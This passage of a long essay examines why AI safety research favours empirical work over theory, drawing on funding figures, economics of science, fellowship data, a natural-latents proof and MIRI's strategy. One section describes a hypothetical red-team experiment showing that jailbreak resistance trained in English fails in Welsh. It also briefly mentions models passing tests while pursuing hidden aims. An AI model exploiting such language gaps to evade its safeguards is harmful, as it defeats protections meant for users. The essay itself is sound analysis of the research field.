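Even a third of the £27m would be a lot of money for theory. That £9m would pay those 12 foundational researchers £100,000 each a year for seven and a half years, ignoring universities' overheads. ARIA, which also supports the Alignment Project, had separately committed £59m to AI with mathematical safety guarantees, as Delaney and colleagues noted. McAleese counted only one person at ARIA, so staff counts can miss most of the research that an organisation funds.

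Grants are less secure than jobs. UK AISI originally said applications for a second round would open in the summer. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The programme's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, with an average of about £450,000, and can pay for a substantial project. They are most useful to people like Bergemann and Morris, who already have professorships and can return to other subjects when the money runs out. An independent theorist like Demski also needs an income after the project ends.

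Theory costs less per person, which should make it easier to fund. A donor with $1m could support eight theorists for a year at $120,000 each, or fewer than three people at the middle of OpenAI's range for oversight researchers. UK AISI is a fairer comparison because its salaries are similar to the theorists', but type-2 researchers also need computing power. AISI offers its grantees cloud computing because many experiments are beyond a normal academic budget. A theorist can often manage with a salary and a few colleagues. If funders still support far more type-2 research, the cost of theory is unlikely to be the reason.

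### How far money moves scientists

Whether these pay differences change what scientists study depends on how much they care about money compared with the work itself. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied whether biologists accepted lower wages for jobs that let them take part in science, for example by publishing their results.

Simply comparing wages would give a misleading answer, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, explains the problem with a simple version of Stern's model, in which a scientist's wage is:

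w = γ + γ(φβ − α)s

Here γ is the scientist's ability, and s is 1 if the job offers scientific freedom and 0 otherwise. β is the value of that freedom to the firm, φ is the scientist's share of that value, and α is how much the scientist enjoys the freedom. If α is larger than φβ, a job that offers the freedom pays less than one that doesn't.

Suppose that φβ is 0.1 and α is 0.3, so that any scientist who takes a job with freedom gives up 20% of their wage. A scientist whose ability is worth $100,000 takes an ordinary job at that wage. A more able scientist, who could earn $150,000 in an ordinary job, takes a job with freedom and earns $120,000. Comparing their wages would suggest that freedom raises pay by 20%, when it lowers it by 20%.

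Stern got around this by studying postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and comparing the offers each person received. The more scientific jobs paid less, even when he left out academic jobs, but the result depended on comparing offers within each person. It also depends on the offers being equally serious and the employers having similar opinions of the candidate.

If alignment researchers are like these biologists, some theorists will accept low pay because they enjoy theory, and their pay will be a poor measure of their work's value. The comparison is imperfect, because lab researchers may not have to choose between high pay and publishing. OpenAI offers high salaries and also expects its oversight researchers to publish results of wider interest. Stern's biologists were also choosing between offers they already had, whereas a theorist with no offers cannot get one by accepting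 less money.

Money can also persuade established scientists to change direction. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers measured this at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which usually lets scientists propose their own topics but sometimes sets aside money for a particular one. In the competitions he studied, the NIH typically set aside $2m to $3m for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children (Myers, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, 2019). He measured how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier work, then looked at who applied.

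A scientist might ignore a large grant because it will attract too many competitors, which would make money seem less persuasive than it is. Myers therefore estimated how many rivals each scientist would expect, and adjusted for this when comparing how strongly larger grants and familiar topics attracted scientists. Both mattered, but familiarity mattered much more, according to the American Economic Association's summary.

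His estimates imply that changing direction is very expensive. The elasticity was about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding would move a scientist's topic by about 1%. A scientist would have to expect roughly $4m to make a 30% change, which is common in the data. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the cost of a qualitatively small change at four times the usual funding, or an extra $1m a year.

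Myers measured the grants' effects by comparing winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had chosen. He wrote in 2019 that both effects faded after four to five years, but his 2024 lecture slides describe the changes of direction as persistent. It is therefore unclear whether scientists who change topic for a grant stay with the new topic after the money runs out.

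These figures probably overstate the cost of moving researchers between types of alignment research. Biologists may have to consider their laboratories and specialised staff, while a programmer can start on a new problem with the same computer. Most of a grant also pays for the research, and people may respond more strongly to a salary, which they can keep. But moving from training neural networks to proving theorems about agents is a much larger change than most of those Myers studied. The Alignment Project largely avoids the need for such a change by paying economists to apply economics and mathematicians to apply mathematics.

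There is also a theoretical reason to think financial rewards attract too many people to work that pays now. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Myers presents in his lecture, a scientist divides their time between two technologies. One sells today, but demand may later shift to the other. By then, a rival may have improved on the scientist's work and taken the reward. Society would still benefit, but the scientist would not, so they spend less time on the second technology than would be best for society.

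For example, suppose that each success improves a technology by 20%, and that there is an even chance that demand will switch and an even chance that a rival will win. A success in the future technology is then worth a fifth as much to the scientist as a success in the current one, but more than a third as much to society. If type-2 research resembles the current technology and type-1 the future one, the labs' salaries will draw too many people into type-2. That comparison assumes demand for type-1 research may eventually come, which its critics doubt. Philanthropists can also fund work before anyone can sell it.

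Myers points out that the difficulty of changing direction can counteract this bias. Scientists who are stuck in an unfashionable field, or who like it, keep working on it until it becomes valuable. Demski's decision to stay in agent foundations is an example. But AI safety has grown mainly by adding new people, who have less to give up by following the salaries. Once they have spent several years training and testing neural networks, they will find it harder to switch to theory.

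## Which work is easier to learn, enter and finish

Type-2 research is easier to begin than type-1 research, and people who do it find out sooner whether they were right. The easier start was philip_b's second reason for its popularity. But a career in type-2 research is harder to enter than this suggests, because so many people now want one. Some fellowships for newcomers accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

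### Prerequisites

One reader of the 2020 post disagreed about the prerequisites, arguing that different lines of work need different knowledge, so which is easier depends on what a person already knows. The reader questioned whether model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, is harder than the statistics of learning, or decision theory harder than neural networks. The reader suspected philip_b of assuming that mathematics is always more demanding, and gave interpretability as a counterexample, since it has few deep theorems but takes a lot of work to understand.

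Richard Ngo's (2023) advice to newcomers in *AGI safety career advice* is closer to philip_b's view. He wrote that people can start deep learning research with first-year undergraduate mathematics and learn the rest as they go, though they need to be able to code. Physicists and mathematicians often plan to study the foundations for a long time because they don't realise how shallow the field is. But alignment theory seemed to him to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine-learning theory, and good philosophical intuitions.

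If Ngo is right, a mathematician can become a competent experimenter much faster than a programmer can become a competent theorist. In the first few weeks, a logician would probably still find decision theory easier than debugging a training run. Over a year or two, though, far more people could qualify for type-2 work.

For its Theory track in autumn 2026, MATS, a ten-week fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, wanted applicants with "serious mathematical maturity". It said that strong candidates had come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. Abram Demski's group on that track described an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill, a pair that few degrees teach together. By that rule, someone who scores 5 out of 10 on both (25) suits the work better than someone who scores 9 on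 one and 2 on the other (18).

For the Empirical track in summer 2026, MATS scored applicants with this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the whole score, compared with 17.5% for machine-learning engineering and 10.5% for software engineering. But according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors in interpretability favoured strong mathematicians, while those in control and oversight favoured software engineers with good soft skills. So the reader was right that type-2 research has no single set of prerequisites. This probably makes it easier to enter, because someone who is weak in one skill can look for a project that relies on another.

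### Places to train

Most of the training is for experimenters. The winter 2027 MATS programme has seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy and Forecasting, Policy and Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding and Field-Building. It offers fellows a $19,200 stipend, free housing and food, and $24,000 worth of computing. The computing is less useful to theorists than to experimenters, because theorists work mostly with pen and paper.

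The imbalance is clearer in the list of mentors. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists more than 30 research groups, or "streams", under Empirical for winter 2027 and six under Theory. Four of those six also appear under Empirical, so only Ngo's and ARC's are purely theoretical. Demski, who had a stream in the autumn, is not on the winter list.

The applicant figures come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of MATS's summer 2026 round. It has no named author, but MATS staff very probably wrote it, because the writer had MATS's internal application records and was helping to design the next round.

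| Stage | Empirical | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,683 | 687 |
| Reached review by mentors | 638 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 147 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 107 | 36 |
| Offers as a share of applicants | 6.4% | 5.2% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, and the table counts them under each one, so the 36 offers listed under Theory include people who also chose other tracks. MATS made 126 offers in total, 107 of them to people who had chosen Empirical. At least 17 of the 36 must therefore have chosen Empirical too (107 + 36 − 126 = 17), and they may have ended up running experiments instead of doing theory. At most 19 had chosen Theory but not Empirical.

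Mentors ranked 33% of the Theory applicants who reached their streams, compared with 23% of the Empirical applicants. But only 48% of the ranked Theory applicants received an offer, compared with 73% of the ranked Empirical applicants. The other ranked Theory applicants went on a waiting list. This looks more like a shortage of places than of able theorists, although the overlap between the tracks makes it hard to be sure.

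### Why posts are hard to win

Other fellowships are even more competitive. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field, reports that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from its author's own research, which was unpublished at the time. Even so, the review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish these programmes in 2026, more than three times McAleese's total for all technical safety research in 2025.

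Employers want researchers who are good at running experiments. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. They sorted researchers into three types. *Iterators* are strong at running experiments and learning quickly from the results, *Connectors* link experiments to theory and come up with new lines of research, and *Amplifiers* manage people and projects. Safety teams at the big AI companies wanted Iterators most, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run. Small technical organisations also wanted Iterators most, while organisations of 10 to 30 people put Amplifiers first and Iterators second.

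Few employers wanted Connectors. A small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's ideas, so it has little use for someone with different ones. One interviewee, asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, replied that there were already many whose ideas were not very good. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals that built on a few established agendas.

Connectors are not the same as type-1 researchers, since most of them can design and run experiments. Paul Christiano was one example of a Connector. But a theorist with a new agenda would face the same lack of demand and would also take longer to train. yams and colleagues thought a capable engineer from another field might need six months or more of study to become a useful Iterator. They knew of no comparable course for Connectors, who learn mainly by reasoning about AI safety at length with busy experts.

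John Teichman repeated the exercise for MATS in late 2025, with 23 interviews. Technical teams still strongly preferred Iterators, but talented junior researchers struggled to get hired because there were too few senior people to supervise them. An organisation with money for five more researchers may have nobody with time to guide them, so it hires only people who can already work alone. It must also avoid hiring mistakes, so it relies heavily on recommendations from researchers it trusts. Employers short of experimenters can therefore still reject most of those who apply.

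The skill these employers found hardest to teach was "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and judge how large a project should be. In summer 2026, MATS tried to measure it by asking applicants to evaluate an imaginary research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, streams ranked 47% of applicants in the top tier on the test and 12% of those who fell below expectations. The test was far from decisive, since a randomly chosen ranked applicant would outscore a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

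A course can teach someone to train a neural network, but thousands of other applicants have taken a similar one. In the summer 2026 round, applicants' scores for machine-learning engineering did not help predict which finalists the streams would rank, perhaps because nearly all the finalists were good enough at it. Type-2 research has therefore become popular because its skills are easy to learn, but its jobs are still hard to get. Fewer people compete to do type-1 research, but very few employers hire for it, as Demski found after leaving MIRI.

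### Feedback from an experiment

An experimenter's main advantage is quick feedback. Suppose a researcher suspects that training a chatbot to resist jailbreaks in English leaves it open to the same jailbreaks in Welsh. The numbers below are invented, but the procedure is typical.

The researcher collects 400 English jailbreaks, translates them into Welsh, and tries both versions on the model. About 30% succeed in each language. The researcher then trains the model to refuse a different set of English jailbreaks and repeats the test. The success rate falls to 5% in English but only to 27% in Welsh. With 400 attempts in each language, chance could easily produce a drop of three percentage points, but hardly one of 25. The suspicion was correct, and the protection has not carried over to Welsh to any extent the test could detect.

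A careful researcher would also test the model on harmless requests, because it may have learned to refuse nearly everything in English. They would recheck which jailbreaks succeeded in Welsh, because whoever decided that may have made mistakes. All of this might take a week or two, and it leads directly to the next experiment, which is to add some Welsh jailbreaks to the training and see whether the model then resists jailbreaks in Basque.

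yams and colleagues describe experienced Iterators as people who predict how each experiment will turn out and know what they will run next as soon as a computer is free. Frequent results correct their intuitions. Ngo advises newcomers to begin with work of this sort, whatever they hope to do later, since it shows them quickly what they are good at.

The result comes quickly, but it applies to only one model and one kind of attack. It does little to help a researcher who cares only about superintelligence judge whether a much more capable system would resist the attack, or whether such a system might pass the test while pursuing some aim of its own.

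### Feedback from a theorem

A theorist may wait much longer to find out whether an idea is right. A conjecture about "natural latents" is a good example, because the researchers who worked on it published their mistakes as well as their results.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents a theory of when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. A person and an AI system might make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. The paper gives conditions under which one agent's latents are guaranteed to be a function of the other's. Anyone who wants an AI system to pursue something people care about would want to know whether the system has a matching concept.

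One of their readers offered an everyday example. On a cold morning the mirror may fog up and you may get goose pimples. If you already know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin by looking at the mirror. And once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature by looking at your skin. Writing X for the mirror, Y for the skin and Λ for the temperature, these conditions are:

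I(X;Y|Λ) ≈ 0, I(Λ;Y|X) ≈ 0, I(Λ;X|Y) ≈ 0

Here I(A;B|C) is how much someone who knows C can still learn about A from B. A latent that meets these conditions is a *stochastic* natural latent. You may not be able to work it out exactly from what you see, just as you can't tell the exact temperature from a foggy mirror.

A *deterministic* natural latent is one you can work out from either observation alone. It must satisfy the first condition and two stricter ones, H(Λ|X) ≈ 0 and H(Λ|Y) ≈ 0, where H(A|B) is how uncertain you still are about A after seeing B. In the example, it would be whether the morning is cold enough to fog the mirror, provided goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

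Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists whose total error is at most C times as large, for some fixed constant C. This is easy to show when the errors are exactly zero, but real data never fit exactly, so a useful theory has to cover approximate cases.

In April 2025, researchers working on natural latents offered $500 for a proof. They then spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves, and in August announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it.

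Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had meant to try for the prize. After it closed, they studied the proof instead, hoping to find a smaller C. About 20 hours in, they found a fatal flaw (Harwood and Gillen, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*). One step of the proof replaced the original latent with a new one, which was supposed to increase the error by only a small multiple. With Lorell's help, they found cases in which the increase had no limit. Lorell (2025) acknowledged the mistake at the end of October and proved a version of the failed step for a different measure of error.

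Harwood and Gillen could not repair the original proof, but they searched by computer for counterexamples. In every case they trusted, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. These results made the conjecture look true but did not bring a proof much closer.

They also tried to show that whenever three very simple latents all do badly, every latent must too. A reader ended this attempt with a counterexample in a short comment. It uses two random strings of 2k bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a perfect latent, yet each of the simple ones has an error of k bits. Theorists can therefore get very fast feedback too, if a claim is precise enough for somebody to find a counterexample.

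Lorell settled the conjecture on 11 August 2026 by publishing a computer-checked proof, almost 16 months after the prize was offered.

The theorem's relevance to AI is still uncertain. It does not prove that trained neural networks contain natural latents, or that a powerful AI system would use the same ones as people. A critic of this research pointed out on LessWrong that nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of pressure, temperature or entropy, though these concepts seem natural now. An intelligent agent can evidently do without a concept that the theory would call natural.

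Wentworth and Lorell have a way to check the theory against data. Researchers can look for three variables such that knowing any one makes the other two independent, a sign of a stochastic natural latent. The theory will be much more credible if such triples are common and useful inside neural networks. If they are rare, however, its supporters could reply that today's networks are too crude, and the argument might go on for years.

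Neither researcher knows whether the work will help with superintelligence. The experimenter at least knows that the method helped with a chatbot, and can improve it in the meantime. The theorist's result will hold whatever kind of AI developers build, but the theorist may have nothing to apply it to.

### Time to a finished result

Researchers can often finish a Type-2 project within a few months, as OpenAI's oversight team does. MATS fellows have ten weeks in the main programme. MATS tells applicants that theory usually takes longer, and it expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results afterwards.

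Ten weeks is often too short for experimenters as well. In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, about 74% of respondents from cohorts 6.0 to 7.1 had published something since the programme, compared with 36% of those from the two most recent cohorts, 8.0 and 8.1. The newer fellows had had less time. These figures probably overstate the publication rate, because successful alumni are more likely to answer, and they don't separate theorists from experimenters.

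The natural latents proof may have been unusually slow, and one case can't establish an average. But the risk of finishing with nothing does seem greater in theoretical work. Ngo thinks most research fails and that success in alignment theory is especially uneven, with a few large successes among many failures. A failed experiment usually leaves some code and a measurement that other people can use. Harwood and Gillen's months of part-time work left numerical evidence and a list of failed approaches, which were useful to other people working on the same problem but to hardly anyone else.

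People early in their careers have the most reason to avoid this risk. yams and colleagues noted that training a Connector takes a lot of resources, partly because the trainee produces few outputs along the way, whereas even an inexperienced Iterator can be useful to a team with many experiments to run.

### What AI tools have changed

Experiments and proofs both take less work with AI. Some teams at frontier labs told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were starting to let AI agents write entire features unaided. Senior engineers benefited most because they could see when an agent's code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted bad code, which somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years.

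The same thing has happened in mathematics. In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen wrote that an automated theorem prover might solve their problem in the next year or two. The proof came seven months later, after Lorell had spent about a month trying different ways to get language models to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gave C = 1,771, whereas the earlier, flawed proof had given 9. Readers soon lowered this to 698 with Anthropic's Fable model, and later to 96. Numerical tests suggest that the true value is near 2.

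Another researcher had spent weeks on the problem with Fable and given up, because the model had found and fixed flaws in its own argument dozens of times and it was unclear how much of the result was real.

Lean checks every step of a proof by computer, which prevents the kind of overlooked error that invalidated the 2025 proof. A person still has to read the theorem statement, because AI models sometimes add assumptions that make a proof easier. In this case, a reader had already written the conjecture in Lean independently, and the new proof worked for that version too. Experimenters have no equally reliable check. If an agent writes the code for a jailbreak test and reports a success rate of 5%, a person still has to find out whether the code counted the right thing.

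In this respect AI may help theorists more than experimenters. But the purpose of deconfusion is understanding, and a proof that nobody understands serves that purpose only partly. Lorell did not try to write this proof out in ordinary prose and is still looking for a simpler version. Theorists who hoped to become less confused about concepts now know that their conjecture is true, but they have learned much less about why. A developer, by contrast, can use a training method that blocks jailbreaks without knowing exactly why it works.

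AI has done less to help people choose what to work on. One contributor to the natural latents discussion admitted using a great deal of AI time on the problem despite not thinking it particularly important to the wider programme. Wentworth and Lorell had expected the result to be a foundation for almost everything that followed, and a proof checker can't settle that disagreement.

Slight evidence suggests that AI may make good research judgement easier to come by, too. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on its test of research taste, and their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 of applicants in the top tier. Evaluating an imaginary project on paper is much easier than choosing a good one and staying with it for a year. Still, the result matters because employers found research taste the hardest skill to teach.

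Type-2 research is easier to learn largely because of the execution it involves, so it will lose some of that advantage if execution keeps getting easier. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. This is a forecast, and MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

### Why easy subjects stay popular

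Even if theory becomes easier, researchers may not move into it. Biologists continued to study the same human genes long after new tools made others accessible. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why some genes attract many papers and others almost none. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and how much of its product is present in common tissues. They trained a statistical model on these features to predict the number of papers on genes excluded from its training data.

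The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With only the 15 most informative features, it was still 0.61. Biologists had long suspected that all 15 affected how easily they could study a gene by traditional methods.

A gene's importance explained much less of the attention it received. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or disease, but they received 13 times as much attention. The same features also predicted how much money the NIH spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73.

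Biologists' early choices of which genes to study had lasting effects. The 16% of genes they had written about by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full paper, although data that could help someone plan an experiment already existed for 83% of these.

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that biologists drop unfamiliar genes when they write up their results. In 148 studies that measured the activity of many genes at once, researchers detected changes in 18,295 genes but mentioned only 161 in titles and abstracts, mostly ones that were already heavily studied. The researchers had little reason to fear that unfamiliar genes would hurt their citations, since biomedical papers about less-studied genes have tended to be cited more since 2001.

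AI safety has some of the same conditions. Experimenters supervise most new researchers, who learn experimental methods and may later teach them to others. This could continue even if AI made proofs as easy to produce as experiments. But most people in AI safety arrived recently, so the field may change direction more easily than biology.

Theorists can also be drawn to easy problems. Stoeger and colleagues suspected that their findings applied to other sciences, and noted that mathematicians studied smooth curves almost exclusively for centuries before turning to infinitely rough ones. A theorist may likewise choose a conjecture about two variables because it is simple enough to prove.

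The comparison with biology is limited because AI safety researchers have no independent measure of which problems matter most. Stoeger and colleagues could compare the attention each gene received with genetic evidence of its role in disease. A similar study of AI safety might show that researchers prefer easy questions, but it could not show that the harder ones they neglect are more important.

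## Preference for near-term results

philip_b's third reason for the popularity of type-2 research was a human bias towards near-term thinking. But people can prefer quick results for at least three reasons, and only one of them is a bias. A researcher may be impatient in a way that conflicts with their own plans. An employer or funder may want results soon, whatever the researcher would like. Or the researcher may have concluded that powerful AI will arrive before slow research can pay off. There is good evidence that this last belief has changed what people in AI safety work on. philip_b offered none for the bias.

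### What present bias predicts

Present bias means giving rewards available now extra weight, beyond any steady discount for delay. The usual model of it dates from the 1960s, but it caught on in economics through David Laibson's work in the 1990s, including *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). A reward that arrives now counts at its full size, x. A reward that arrives after t years, where t > 0, is worth:

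β·δ^t·x

Here δ measures ordinary patience. If δ is 0.9, each extra year of waiting reduces the value by 10%. β measures present bias. It is 1 for someone without the bias and lower for someone who marks down everything that isn't immediate.

Suppose Project A yields 10 now and Project B yields 30 in six years, and δ is 0.9:

| Person | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias (β = 1) | 10 | 15.9 | B |
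| Present bias (β = 0.5) | 10 | 8.0 | A |
| Present bias (β = 0.5), both projects a year later | 4.5 | 7.2 | B |

Anyone whose β is below about 0.63 would choose A. The last row shows how present bias differs from plain impatience. Someone who chooses A today would choose B for next year, then switch to A when next year came. In the lecture *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010), Laibson gives the example of choosing between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour. Many people who would take the shorter massage today would wait the extra hour for the longer one if both were a week away.

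A researcher with this bias might plan to start on theory after the next experiment, then make the same plan again when that experiment ends. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in *Doing It Now or Later* that people who don't foresee their own present bias put off tasks that require effort before any reward, and do tasks too soon when the reward comes first. Learning the mathematics for type-1 research requires effort before any reward. One could look for the bias by surveying new researchers about what they intend to work on in three years and checking later whether they did.

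Present bias has a weakness as an explanation for the popularity of type-2 research, because a typical experiment takes months and β therefore reduces the value of its results too. If Project A's reward of 10 came after one year, the biased person in the table would value it at 4.5 and B at 8.0, and would choose B. The bias can favour type-2 research only through rewards that come almost at once, such as a salary or a test result the same afternoon. Experimenters get more of these, but it is unclear whether they matter enough to decide what someone works on for years.

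### The same choice without a bias

Now take someone who has no present bias and doesn't discount the future at all. They believe, however, that each year carries a probability h that work on Project B will stop mattering, perhaps because powerful AI arrives first. B's expected value is then 30(1 − h)^6, and the two projects are equally good when:

30(1 − h)^6 = 10, so h ≈ 0.167

A is the better choice if the risk is above about 17% a year, because B then has less than a one in three chance of still mattering after six years. For someone who also discounts by 10% a year, A is better if the risk is above about 7.5%.

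The choice alone therefore can't show the motive, and neither can a headcount like McAleese's. Asking which project each person would choose if both started a year from now might show it. The person with present bias would switch to B, while the person who fears that time is short would still choose A. If they were choosing a project to start now and learned that powerful AI was certainly fifty years away, only the second person would switch to B.

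### Why MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations

MIRI's leaders had long been the main backers of agent foundations, so their reasons for abandoning it are the best evidence of how beliefs about the time remaining affect type-1 research. According to MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the rapid progress of AI led Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the agent foundations team, to doubt that it would produce results in time.

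MIRI had explained the wider change in an earlier strategy update. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Some of its staff had also been surprised by how impressive GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were, and by how seriously policymakers took warnings about extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described growing hope, relatively speaking, that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

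In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Their median answer was nine years and their mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within nine years, and the risk is the same every year, h is about 7.4%, less than half the break-even rate. Project B would then be worth 18.9, much more than A.

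But with the same risk, B falls below 10 if the theory takes more than about 14 years to produce results. The poll therefore supports the decision only if agent foundations needed well over another decade, or if the leaders were more pessimistic than their staff. Both are plausible. MIRI had made this research its focus in 2013 and, by its own account, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

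Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason besides time. They believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to become more intelligent first, for instance by uploading human minds to computers, and then work on alignment. Someone who believes this would doubt that today's theorists could succeed even if they had several decades. In the comments on the June newsletter, a MIRI employee wrote that the leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee still thought it was good that the research existed.

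The leaders did not move to type-2 research, so none of this looks much like present bias. They had already tried a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, and Soares wrote in December 2020 that it had "largely failed". In 2024 they prioritised policy and public communication, hoping to gain time. Short timelines are a reason to leave type-1 research. Type-2 research can be finished sooner, but that is a reason to switch to it only for people who expect it to help with the systems they fear, such as superintelligence.

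The decision had critics inside and outside MIRI. Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought research was what MIRI could do better than others in the medium to long term, and she wanted more experimental staff as well as theory that regulators could use. A reader of the June newsletter pointed out that a pause is useful because researchers can use the extra time. So an organisation campaigning for one would seem to have a reason to keep paying for theory. The employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more, so its doubt was about this programme in particular.

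### Leaving the theory for AI to finish

Even people who expect powerful AI soon may have a reason to work on theory. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI systems may be able to continue research that people have no time to finish. People will have to tell these systems what to work on, and with a partly developed agenda they can do this better and rely less on the AI's own judgement. Partial progress on agent foundations could therefore be useful even if people alone would need decades to finish the work.

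In the earlier example, this means B keeps some of its value when AI arrives early. Suppose such AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year. Project B then has only a 12% chance of six undisturbed years, so it is worth 3.5. But if an unfinished theory is worth a quarter as much as a finished one, B is worth about 10 again. This likely overstates B's value, because a theory interrupted in its first year would probably be worth less than one interrupted in its fifth.

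One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought that short timelines made such research about ten times less useful, which would cut B from 30 to 3. Theory also takes time away from monitoring current models and from policy work, and a mistaken theory might lead AI researchers in the wrong direction. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected theorists of motivated reasoning, since they would naturally look for reasons why their work still mattered. The same suspicion applies equally to an experimenter with a well-paid job at a lab, who benefits from believing that there is no time for theory.

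Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, doubted that AI systems would ever take up an agenda that the labs' leaders didn't respect, and advised theorists to work on their credibility. John Wentworth replied that models nearly as good as the best are available to the public, so outsiders can direct the research themselves. Others expected the labs to keep most of their computing power for their own projects, or to stop selling access to their strongest models.

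The AI-written proof of the natural latents conjecture slightly supports Wentworth's view, but people had already stated that conjecture precisely. Much of the work in agent foundations is finding the right question, which is harder to delegate to AI.

The AI would also have to finish the theory in time. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. If so, AI systems could become dangerous before they finish the theory meant to make them safe. And people would have to trust the AI that finished it, even though the theory is meant to show when an AI can be trusted.

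### Waiting, and planning for several timelines

There is also a case for waiting until it is clearer what form advanced AI will take. Research on one kind of model may be wasted if developers abandon it, and people who start later will have better tools. This argument is stronger against type-2 research, which depends on the details of existing systems. Jurkovic similarly suggested that people working on long-term bets should delay engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap.

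The argument for waiting is weaker if today's methods lead directly to advanced AI, as prosaic alignment researchers expect. Running experiments now also trains people who can later work on other problems. One reason not to delay theoretical work is that its steps often have to be done in order, so a larger group that starts in ten years may be unable to catch up.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares how much difference an effort would make if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is. Longer timelines give people more time to improve their understanding and gather resources. The effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be about two to six times as large in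 2035 as in 2027.

MacAskill and Taylor also estimate that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30 to 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. A researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that scenario. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately could plausibly do this, but they expect funders to achieve more by planning for 2035. Forethought calls this a rough note, has limited confidence in its methods, and warns that postponing all work aimed at longer timelines has downsides.

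Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the field should maintain a portfolio of work because nobody knows when AI will transform the world. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that people should specialise even if they share the same beliefs about timelines, with those at frontier labs and in key government jobs focusing more on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones. On this view, an Anthropic researcher who runs experiments and a student who learns decision theory might agree completely about when AGI will arrive.

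### Short horizons in companies

An employer can set short deadlines even for researchers willing to work on longer projects, as OpenAI does with its three-to-six-month oversight projects. Whether companies neglect long-term research in general is harder to show, because nobody can count the projects they never started.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) studies this preference using cancer drugs. A company usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, so a trial takes longer if the patients would have survived for years anyway. A private company funded a three-year trial for prostate cancer that had spread through the body, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that had not spread.

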